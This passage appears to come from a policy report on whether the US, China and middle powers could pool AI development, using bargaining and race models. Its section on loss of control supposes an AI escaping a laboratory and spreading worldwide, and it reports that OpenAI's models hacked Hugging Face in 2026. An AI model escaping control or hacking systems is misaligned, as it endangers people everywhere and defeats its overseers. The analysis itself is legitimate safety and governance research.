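Most of Europe's new computing power would come from the gigafactories. In July 2026, the Commission invited bids for up to seven, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen EU countries signed the agreement to buy computing time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

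The call defines the size of the seven gigafactories as a multiple of Europe's most powerful existing AI computing centre. Four sites would eventually have at least three times as many advanced chips as that centre, and three larger ones at least four times as many. If the benchmark is JUPITER, the larger sites would have about 96,000 chips each, close to the 100,000 that Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports for every site. All seven together would have about 576,000, more than half of the 1,079,000 that Abecassis and colleagues counted in the United States in October 2025. However, the American total will have grown a great deal before the European sites open.

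Governments would not control most of this capacity. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU will promise to buy computing time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of each site's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match this. If governments' share of the computing time matches their share of that cost, they would have roughly a third. The operators could sell the rest to anyone, including large American cloud companies. So far the EU has committed only €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

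In October the Commission moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). The lack of bids may not mean much, since bidders often wait until the last weeks. By mid-November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies had formed a group to bid for a gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Evertiq, *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics*, 2026).

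### Whether a pool could reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues claim that a partnership of middle powers can produce frontier models without matching American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which used better designs to come fairly close to the best models of their time for less money. They want the partnership to bet on new methods and on making AI reliable enough for hospitals, banks and governments, hoping these customers will accept a slightly weaker model if they can trust it.

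DeepSeek's example offers a middle-power pool only limited reassurance. By the blueprint's own figures for October 2025, China had almost three times as much compute as the six G7 members other than the United States. Even so, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. A pool with less compute than China would need better ideas or better researchers to do as well, while also coordinating several governments.

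Pursuing new methods is more promising, because a good idea doesn't always need the largest computer. But if EFAI published a better way to train models, American companies could apply it within months, using far more chips. The members would stay ahead only if the method needed little compute or they kept it secret, and secrecy would conflict with the open science that is supposed to attract researchers.

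A partnership that quickly spent what CFG proposes might get within several months of the frontier. What middle powers had committed by December 2026 would not get them that close. They are limited less by what they can afford than by how much they have been willing to put into one project. The €10 billion of public money planned for the gigafactories exceeds the projected cost of the leading training run in 2028, but they would split it among seven sites and buy only part of the computing time.

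### Whether a weaker pool is worth having as a bargaining chip

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the partnership would be useful even if it did not lead in AI, because members would have more influence over international rules and the United States and China would find it harder to set those rules alone.

This can work because a country with a better outside option can demand better terms. Ben, the smaller baker, earns 30,000 euros alone, so he might accept that much from Anna in a merger. Suppose he could instead open a shop with Clara, another small baker, and earn 38,000. Anna would have to offer him at least 38,000 as long as she believed he could do this, even if he never did.

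But if Ben could earn 45,000 with Clara, he and Anna wouldn't merge, because they would need 105,000 between them and the merged shop earns only 100,000. A very successful middle-power pool could likewise make a later project with the United States less likely. Governments that mainly want independence wouldn't mind, but those that see the pool as a way to negotiate a better position in an American project would.

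Middle powers can gain from forming a bloc even if they have no rival technology, as European governments did when they negotiated over Intelsat. Belfield likewise values a rival allied project partly because it would cause trouble for the United States.

But a middle-power pool would depend for its chips on the United States, the country it wanted to bargain with. Abecassis and colleagues accept that enough computing power means, in practice, American GPUs, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. Those companies cannot promise that Washington will keep granting export licences, and the chip rule of November 2026 showed how quickly it can change the terms. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines in return, but it can already do that without a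 pool.

A bargaining chip must also be something its owner can withhold. EFAI is committed to open science, so the United States and China will receive many of its results without offering anything in return. The founders could still withhold access to their market, their researchers' work on other projects and their support for international rules.

Abecassis and colleagues add that a pool that fell short would still leave its members with skilled researchers, good data and governments that understand AI. If progress stalled, they argue, the cost would be modest and the data centres would still be useful. That argument is fair for a laboratory on EFAI's scale but weaker for a €30 billion programme, because CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so much of the hardware would soon need replacing. Abecassis and colleagues also concede that only models able to compete at the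 frontier would free members from dependency and weakness. Members of a weaker pool would still have to buy American or Chinese AI, though perhaps on better terms.

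## How the size of the lead changes the room for agreement

A leader that is further ahead will ask for a larger share of a joint project, but a laggard with poorer prospects will settle for less, so a bigger lead doesn't by itself make a deal less likely. Whether it helps or hinders agreement depends on what else changes with it, such as how dangerous the race is and how easily the leader could break its commitments.

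### The zone of agreement for two states

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Two states can either race to build AGI or build it together. The winner of the race gets a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. The leader wins with probability *p*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and a joint project with the lower probability *e*. A catastrophe leaves both states with nothing. In a joint project, the leader gets a share *s* of the prize and the laggard gets the rest.

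Racing is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the leader, because it must win and also avoid a catastrophe. The joint project is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore joins only if its share is at least

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *e*).

The laggard wins the race with probability 1 − *p*. By the same reasoning, it joins only if the leader's share is at most

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (1 − *e*).

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent in a race and 5 percent in a joint project. The zone of agreement then depends on the leader's chance of winning as follows:

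| Leader's chance of winning a race | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest leader's share the laggard accepts | What the laggard gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 58% | 42% to 58% |
| 80% | 67% | 83% | 17% to 33% |
| 95% | 80% | 96% | 4% to 20% |

The size of the lead changes where the zone lies but not its width, which is always 16 percentage points. The width is (*d* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), which doesn't depend on *p*. It measures how much value the states save by making a catastrophe less likely, and corresponds to the extra 10,000 euros that the two bakers would earn by merging. If the joint project were no safer than the race, the zone would shrink to a single point.

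With these numbers, the United States would accept the 52 percent in Forethought's alliance plan only if it thought its chance of winning alone was about 62 percent or less.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found the same pattern in disputes that could end in war. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war for the whole sum, but fighting would cost each $20. War is worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30, which leaves a $40 range of possible agreements. If one state's chance of winning rose to 80 percent, it would want at least $60 and the other would accept almost anything, so the range would still be $40 wide. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise concludes that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning an AI race might still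 gain from a treaty, and that the laggard could offer concessions if the leader was reluctant.

These examples assume that half the prize is worth at least half as much as the whole. Fearon thinks this is reasonable for war, because few leaders would gamble everything if they could have a guaranteed share instead. But a government that cares mainly about being first may value half the prize much less. If both governments valued a share at its square, for example, half the prize would be worth only a quarter as much as the whole. In an even race, each would then need about 65 percent of the prize, so no split could satisfy both.

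### When a close race is more dangerous

The risk of catastrophe may depend on the lead, because a developer with a rival close behind has less time to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this with teams that differ in capability. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety and otherwise causes a disaster.

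When the teams can see each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the teams are so hostile that they consider losing as bad as a disaster. A leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.4, the second team could win with a safety level just below 0.1, and would rather take that small chance of winning safely than lose. A leader ahead by 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent. Less hostility also lets the leader be more careful, because the second team has less reason to take risks to avoid losing.

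The model is far too simple to predict real risks, but if they followed a similar pattern, the zone of agreement would change with the size of the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent in an even race, 10 percent when the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning, and 5 percent in a joint project, with or without a big lead. The zone would be 37 points wide in the even race but only 5 with the big lead, so rivals would gain most from pooling when they were close.

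Armstrong and colleagues mention joint projects as one way to reduce hostility between teams. They also find that a disaster is less likely with fewer teams in most situations, which is another reason to merge. The pattern could weaken if a laggard far behind became reckless, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, suggests that a laggard with little capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

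### Disagreement about who would win

Two governments may also disagree about *p*. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, while the laggard puts the leader's chance at 60 percent. With the risks from the first example, the leader wants at least 67 percent of the project. The laggard, which gives itself a 40 percent chance of winning, wants at least 34 percent. Together they want at least 101 percent, so they have no zone of agreement.

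The zone disappears when their estimates differ by more than (*d* − *e*)/(1 − *d*), which is about 19 percentage points here. A disagreement of 10 points would leave a zone about 7 points wide. Disagreement closes the zone only if each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does. If both were pessimistic about their own chances, the zone would be wider.

Fearon argues that two governments can keep disagreeing, even when both would gain from finding the truth, because each has secret information and a reason to exaggerate its strength, so the other doesn't believe what it says. Proof might settle the disagreement, but it could also destroy the advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had good intelligence on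 the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it couldn't prove this without giving Russia useful warning of its plans.

Governments would face a similar problem in AI. The United States could show China its best unreleased models to prove how far ahead it is, but this might help China catch up. China could reveal how many smuggled chips it has, but this might help American officials stop the smuggling.

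Even governments with the same facts might disagree, because a lead in months is hard to convert into a chance of winning. Stanford's AI Index and Epoch AI's estimates already give different impressions of the gap between American and Chinese models. In the formula Roussel and colleagues use, doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the leader's chance of winning from 80 percent to 67 percent. That 13-point drop is more than two thirds of the 19 points that would close the zone. Neither government appears to have published an estimate of its own chances.

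Sharing information could reduce the disagreement but might make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give two very hostile teams, whose capabilities range from 0 to 1, a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither knows any capabilities, including its own, and a 67 percent chance if both know all capabilities. Other models are less discouraging. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

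### Terms that a government will not go below

A government may refuse a share that it considers humiliating or unsafe, even if the share is worth more than racing. Suppose a lagging great power will not join for less than a quarter of the project. This makes no difference in an even race, because it would get at least 42 percent anyway. When the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, the range of shares both sides would accept shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 8. At 95 percent the range disappears, because the leader wants at least 80 percent of the project, which leaves at most 20 percent for the lagging state.

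The leader may also have a minimum. If it insisted on 60 percent, close to the United States' share of votes when Intelsat began, an even race would leave no room for agreement, because the laggard would accept the leader having at most 58 percent.

Some evidence that minimum terms matter comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and companies racing to build AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. They came to think that the best outcomes often require agreements that protect each state's autonomy and values. These are the organisers' impressions of players, who had much less at stake than real governments.

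A state that can't concede enough in one area can sometimes make up for it in another. Fearon argues that states can usually divide what they are fighting over or pay each other for it, and cites the United States buying Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A leading state could similarly offer a lagging one money, chips or trade concessions instead of votes in the shared project. But domestic politics can rule out such compromises. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have taken turns as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that nobody seems to have proposed it.

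Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states have room to agree even over a prize they can't divide. They could draw lots, with each side given the same chance of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might then fight anyway. In an AI project, a government that lost a vote or a draw over control of the system would have the same temptation, so whether states would keep a promise to accept the result matters more than whether they can divide control.

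### When power shifts after the deal

The commitment problem that kept Ben the baker out of a merger can also arise in the two-state example. Suppose the states start with even chances, and the leader offers the laggard half of a joint project. By the time the AI is ready, the leader would have an 80 percent chance of winning if the race resumed, perhaps because the laggard has closed its own programme. The leader could then insist on at least 67 percent by threatening to leave, so the laggard can count on at most 33 percent. Racing from the start is worth as much to the laggard as a 42 percent share, so it turns down the offer, even though a half share it could count on would be better than racing.

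No promise is enough if the leader's chance of winning will rise by more than 19 percentage points before the states divide the prize. The same limit applies to disagreement about the facts, but this problem can arise even when the states agree on them completely. Better intelligence or inspections would not help unless they also changed what the leader could gain by leaving.

Fearon uses this logic to explain preventive wars. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect the rising state to attack. His example is German leaders in 1914, who were more willing to risk war because they saw Russian military power growing. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength against Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise.

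Powell derives the general result that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the states save by not fighting. In his basic example, if war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake and governments care enough about the future, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning causes a war.

Sharing can also shift power towards the laggard, which worries the leader. Fearon compares concessions that strengthen the other side to giving up strategic territory. In 1939, Finland refused to cede small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to demand more. Similarly, a state that hands over model weights gives its partner a better starting point for its own programme.

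States can sometimes still reach agreement when a concession strengthens the side that receives it. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, and they never fight as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. A state leading in AI could make a series of small concessions by selling access to its best model month by month, whereas handing over a copy of the weights would be one large concession.

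Power can shift during an agreement even if both sides obey it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the laggard is six months behind and both states keep adding chips. If the laggard secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to close the six-month gap, because copying the leader would help less as the gap narrowed. After two years of pause, its extra chips would let it catch up in 5.7 months, although the gap between the models had not changed. The leader would have less than half as much time to notice and respond. The numbers are illustrative and the model is about pausing, but a joint project that banned outside training would face the same problem if its members kept their own chips.

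### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues published a model that applies the size of the lead directly to superintelligence. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that pauses develops AI with full precautions, while one that races moves faster but causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it wins. The result depends on four variables:

- the capability gap, which determines each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice
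- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the benefit of a safe win, which counts as 1
- the uncertainty about the technology, σ, which makes a given lead less decisive

Depending on these variables, the two states are in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, each would pause if it were sure that the other would, but both may race out of fear. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Preemption, both race.

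Each state has a threshold for the cost of losing control, above which it prefers to pause as long as its rival pauses too. If *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both pause, the leader's threshold is

*C* = (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The laggard's threshold is the same except that *P* replaces (1 − *P*). A state that will probably lose has more to gain from speeding up, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. Each state also has a higher threshold above which it would pause even if its rival raced.

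For enemies in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (*W* = 1 and σ = 0.1), the formulas give these thresholds:

| | Either state, even chances | Leader with an 80% chance | Laggard with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 2.9 | 14.8 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, so that *C* is 2. If each had an even chance of winning the race, they could agree to pause if they trusted each other. If the leader had an 80 percent chance of winning, the laggard would race whatever the leader did, and the leader would race in response.

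If *C* were 5, a state with the big lead would pause even if the laggard raced, and the laggard would then prefer to pause too. With even chances, either state would still race if it expected the other to. A big lead therefore makes a pause less likely when governments are moderately worried about losing control, but more reliable when they are very worried.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that laggards take more risks. In the experiment, human participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players were not governments, but the result suggests that a wide gap may be more dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues' model implies.

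Roussel and colleagues model a pause, and their results don't carry over directly to a joint project. When both states pause in the model, the leader keeps its lead and still wins 80 percent of the time, so even a little fear of catastrophe is enough for it to agree. In a joint project it would have to share the technology and some control, so a leader willing to pause might still refuse to join.

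Pooling could make the laggard more willing to stop racing, because it would reduce the winner's advantage. If a laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning could count on 30 percent of the value even if it lost, *W* would fall to 0.7, and the laggard's lower threshold would drop from 3.1 to 1.9. But this works only if the laggard trusts the leader to share after winning.

The model also assumes that the states choose only once, agree on how bad losing control would be, and stop competing when one of them builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues suggest relaxing these assumptions in future work.

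### Bargaining near parity and across a wide gap

Two states near parity could offer each other similar shares in the project, so neither would have to accept a place that looked inferior. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about close races, these states would also gain the most from ending their race. But a leader that expected to keep its lead would find equal terms hard to accept, and each side could easily believe it was about to pull ahead.

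Cheating is also harder to deter near parity. If the laggard in Gan's model had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The states would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it from cheating. Under Gan's cost assumptions, they would not be willing to pay for that much, so the agreement would never start, although it could if monitoring cost half as much.

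A joint project might create this problem even if its members started far apart. Sharing the project's best models would bring the laggard closer to the leader, and any member that secretly left would start from the same point as the others. The leader could limit this by keeping most of the chips, but the laggard would then depend more on the leader's goodwill.

When the lead is large, the leader can in theory satisfy the laggard with a small share of the project. In the two-state example, a laggard with a 5 percent chance of winning would accept about 4 percent. With the example's other numbers unchanged, China would accept the share of under 1 percent in Forethought's plan only if it thought the United States had about a 99 percent chance of winning, although the plan's other benefits would make up part of the difference. But a leader that is nearly certain to win, and has time to be careful,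 has little reason to offer more.

A medium-sized lead may leave the most room for agreement once both sides have minimum terms. If the leader insists on at least 60 percent of the project and the laggard on at least 25 percent, both can accept a deal in the example only when the leader's chance of winning is between about 53 and 89 percent. Stafford and Trager (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *The IAEA Solution* with a different model, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the lead is neither too small nor too large.

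The United States and China could be in this middle range now and still fail to agree. American leaders might wait for better terms if they expected their advantage in chips to widen their lead, and China might not trust them to honour an agreement.

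## Whether shared fear of losing control of AI makes leaders willing to pool

A leader that expects to win an AI race still has a selfish reason to share, because the race might end in disaster for the winner too. In the two-state example, both states could gain from an agreement only because a joint project was safer than a race. A state that can pay for its own AI may therefore care more about the safety of a joint project than about the money it would save.

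### How this danger differs from a military threat

A country can protect itself against a rival's weapons by building better ones, but a lead in AI doesn't protect it against loss of control, because the leader is the first to build systems powerful enough to escape control. If an American company lost control of such a system, Americans would be in as much danger as anyone else.

A rival's carelessness can also cause the disaster. A Soviet accident with an atomic bomb would mainly have killed Soviet citizens, but an AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory could spread to any country with computers. Suppose a careful leader has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and a laggard that cuts corners and builds an equally capable AI a few months later has a 15 percent chance. If the two risks are independent and either failure would ruin both countries, the total risk is about 19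 percent. Even if the leader's own AI were perfectly safe, the leader would still face the laggard's 15 percent risk.

This gives the leader a reason to care how its rival builds AI, but not necessarily a reason to share. A leader might expect to finish first and then use its AI to stop the rival or defend against the rival's mistakes. It would then worry mainly about its own 5 percent risk, which it might hope to reduce by slowing down once it was well ahead.

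### What a leader has to believe

Onni Aarne and James Petrie work out how worried a state must be in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The guarantees in the title are proposed devices on AI chips that would let countries check or restrict what each other's chips do. In their model, a state prefers a treaty based on such devices to a race if

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

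The inputs are:

- *U*, the value of winning the race safely, where cooperating counts as 1
- *d*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides
- *w*, the state's chance of winning if it races

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The catastrophes include war and misuse of AI as well as loss of control.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent. A state then prefers the treaty if its chance of winning is below 74 percent. They also find that a leader with an 80 percent chance may still gain by joining, but this requires slightly different values. With the values above, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that leader, compared with 1 for the treaty. The leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the laggard's concessions made the treaty at least 8 percent more valuable to it.

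The same formula gives the risk that would persuade other leaders:

| Value of winning (*U*) | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Any risk | 17% | 30% |
| 2 | Any risk | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 65% |

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. Aarne and Petrie set *U* at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that only wanted to keep its present position would put *U* near 1, while one that valued every extra resource equally might put it between 2 and 10. A government that talks of global dominance is probably closer to the second.

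Aarne and Petrie's 10 percent risk figure rests partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because they expect a race without coordination to be more dangerous and because they also count lesser catastrophes. They exclude cases in which governments see little risk, since those governments would not be negotiating. But a leading state will act on its own estimate, which may be far lower than the researchers'.

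Two of the model's simplifications make the treaty look better than it would to a real leader. First, the model treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would need to put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 21 percent, rather than 17, before joining. Second, the model assumes cooperation has no risk of its own. If cooperation left a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the same leader would join only if it put the risk from racing above 25 percent.

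### When competitors slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two competitors would slow down without anyone forcing them. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold is the highest level of AI capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than racing.

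Neither firm risks disaster while both are below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both are at risk, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further past it. Even during a pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with that firm's capability. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

The firms can avoid the risk by pacing, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. But a firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so each is tempted to go faster. What they do depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

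| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up if both pace, and the upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it paces alone. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to pace alone. With a hazard of 0.9, two equal firms would each earn 0.40 if both paced and 0.34 if both raced, measured against their starting profits. Yet a firm that expected its rival to race would race too. Katzke and Futerman describe the same problem of trust between states.

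Because the risk depends only on the most capable AI, the leader can lower the risk for both firms by slowing down while it is ahead. When pacing works, the leader holds back, the follower races until it catches up, and then both go slowly. The leader gives up its whole lead even though it shares no technology.

A leading state will pause only if safety is not too far behind its AI's capabilities. If its AI is already well past the point where it becomes dangerous, the state would have to give up a lot of growth to pause and would still be in danger for a long time, so it keeps racing. If a leader waits for clear signs of danger, stopping may no longer seem worthwhile by the time they appear.

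Faster safety research reduces what a state gives up by pacing. If the threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises in proportion to the distance from safety, racing can remain stable even if safety research almost keeps up with it.

#### Hidden capability

Companies often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can't close by racing later.

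If the hazard is low, firms don't pace, however short the delay. If it is high enough, they can pace however long the delay, although racing is still possible. In between, they can pace only if the delay is short. In the example (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard), raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest delay at which firms can pace about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. The United States and China would find this harder to arrange, since each would have to let the other's evaluators, or neutral ones, see its best unreleased models.

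#### From firms to states

The players in this model are firms that want profits, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government should fear disaster more than a firm does, because it would lose citizens as well as income, and that greater fear would make pacing easier.

Governments may also care more than firms about being ahead of each other. If β rose from 1 to 1.9 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, while the upper one would stay at 1. Close rivals gain almost nothing when both race, so they would do better by pacing even when the hazard is small. But they could still end up racing at almost any hazard below 1, so trust would matter more. The model also has no point at which one side wins for good, so a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest has a stronger reason to race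 than any firm in the model.

### Slowing down separately or building together

The competitors keep their own AI in both models and in Roussel and colleagues' model of a pause, so a leader willing to slow down might still refuse to share technology or control. A workable slowdown would also make a joint project less attractive.

In the two-state example, the risk was 20 percent in a race and 5 percent in a joint project, and the zone of agreement was 16 percentage points wide. Suppose the states could instead slow down separately, which would cut the risk to 7 percent and leave the leader's chance of winning at 80 percent. The leader would then want at least 78 percent of a joint project, and the laggard would agree to give it at most 80 percent. The zone of agreement would shrink to 2 points.

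The case for pooling is much stronger if a separate slowdown is impossible, for example because neither state can tell whether the other is cheating. The states would then have to choose between a joint project and a race, and the full 16 points would be available. Plan A's supporters think that inspections would make a separate slowdown possible. If they are right, fear of losing control is a reason to choose Plan A over a joint laboratory.

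### What pooling does to the risk

A merger ends the race between its members. It may also remove a source of accidents if each developer adds its own risk, as in the example of the careful leader and the careless laggard. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally capable developers are no more dangerous than one, so merging them would help only by removing the pressure to race.

A joint laboratory would also let its members see each other's progress on work done inside it before release. This would shorten the delay that makes pacing fragile. But the laboratory would not reveal a member's secret national project, whose staff could use what they had learned in the joint one.

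Members could also share safety research, which might raise the safety threshold faster. But governments don't need to build AI together to share it. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

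Pooling could also make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models laboratories that share computing power, data and designs but still compete to release AI first. They reach the point of release sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. In the model, the chance of a safe release is 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of safety research and τ is the time spent on it. If λ is 0.5 per year, the chance of an unsafe release after four years of research is about 14 percent. If pooling cut the time to two years, that chance would rise to about 37 percent unless safety research went twice as fast.

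Kapelko proposes that an intermediary arrange such deals, charge a fee equal to the harm they cause, and spend the money on safety research. This works only if that research doesn't also make AI more capable. The warning applies most directly to an alliance that pools resources while it races China. A global monopoly could use its faster progress to reach a safe stopping point and wait there if its members agreed.

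A single project would also be a single point of failure. A flaw in its main model would affect every member, and outsiders would have no comparable AI to help them find the flaw or fight back. The AI company Hugging Face faced a smaller version of this problem after OpenAI's models hacked it in the summer of 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model. Under a global monopoly, the team might have had no other model to turn to.

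### How seriously governments take the risk

The American and Chinese leaders talk about the risk differently. Before his summit with Xi in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi said that AI development should always be under human control.

Roytburg points out that Xi's statement closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council a day earlier, and that it let Beijing present itself as the responsible power. Xi also wanted looser American controls on chips, so he had reason to sound cooperative. The statement doesn't show how likely he thinks a loss of control is, or what he would give up to prevent one.

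American officials have been more willing to discuss risks than Trump's statements suggest, but they have concentrated on dangers other than losing control of AI. Before the September talks, they wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent then proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. They could use such a channel to report an escaped AI, but it would be just as useful for reporting an ordinary attack or clearing up a misunderstanding.

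The clearest agreement about human control of AI concerns weapons. In 2024 the US and Chinese presidents pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. David Edelman, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, calls this a hopeful sign because officials in each country had suspected the other of putting AI close to nuclear launch decisions. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should also be involved in any major military operation, Bessent told CNBC. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work. These commitments cover only what governments allow AI to do, so they offer no protection if governments lose control of it.

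Fear of AI has also given American officials a reason to stay ahead. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each country sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). If a government thinks the danger comes from its rival's AI rather than from the race, greater fear will make it more eager to win. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, *U* would rise along with *d*, and the two changes could cancel out.

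Observers disagree about why the American and Chinese governments are talking about AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the September agenda. The former American officials interviewed in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses. A government could want that information even if it had no fear in common with China.

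Neither government appears to have published its own estimate of the risk. If American leaders valued winning twice as much as cooperating and thought they had an 80 percent chance of winning, they would have to put the risk of catastrophe above 38 percent before they preferred even a treaty to competing. A president who thought the risk was that high would be unlikely to want AI to stay as it is.

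People in the industry have shown more alarm. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called for pacing in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways for governments to check each other's promises and a global alert system. He and Altman asked governments for shared rules and faster reporting of incidents. Under these proposals, their companies would still build AI separately.

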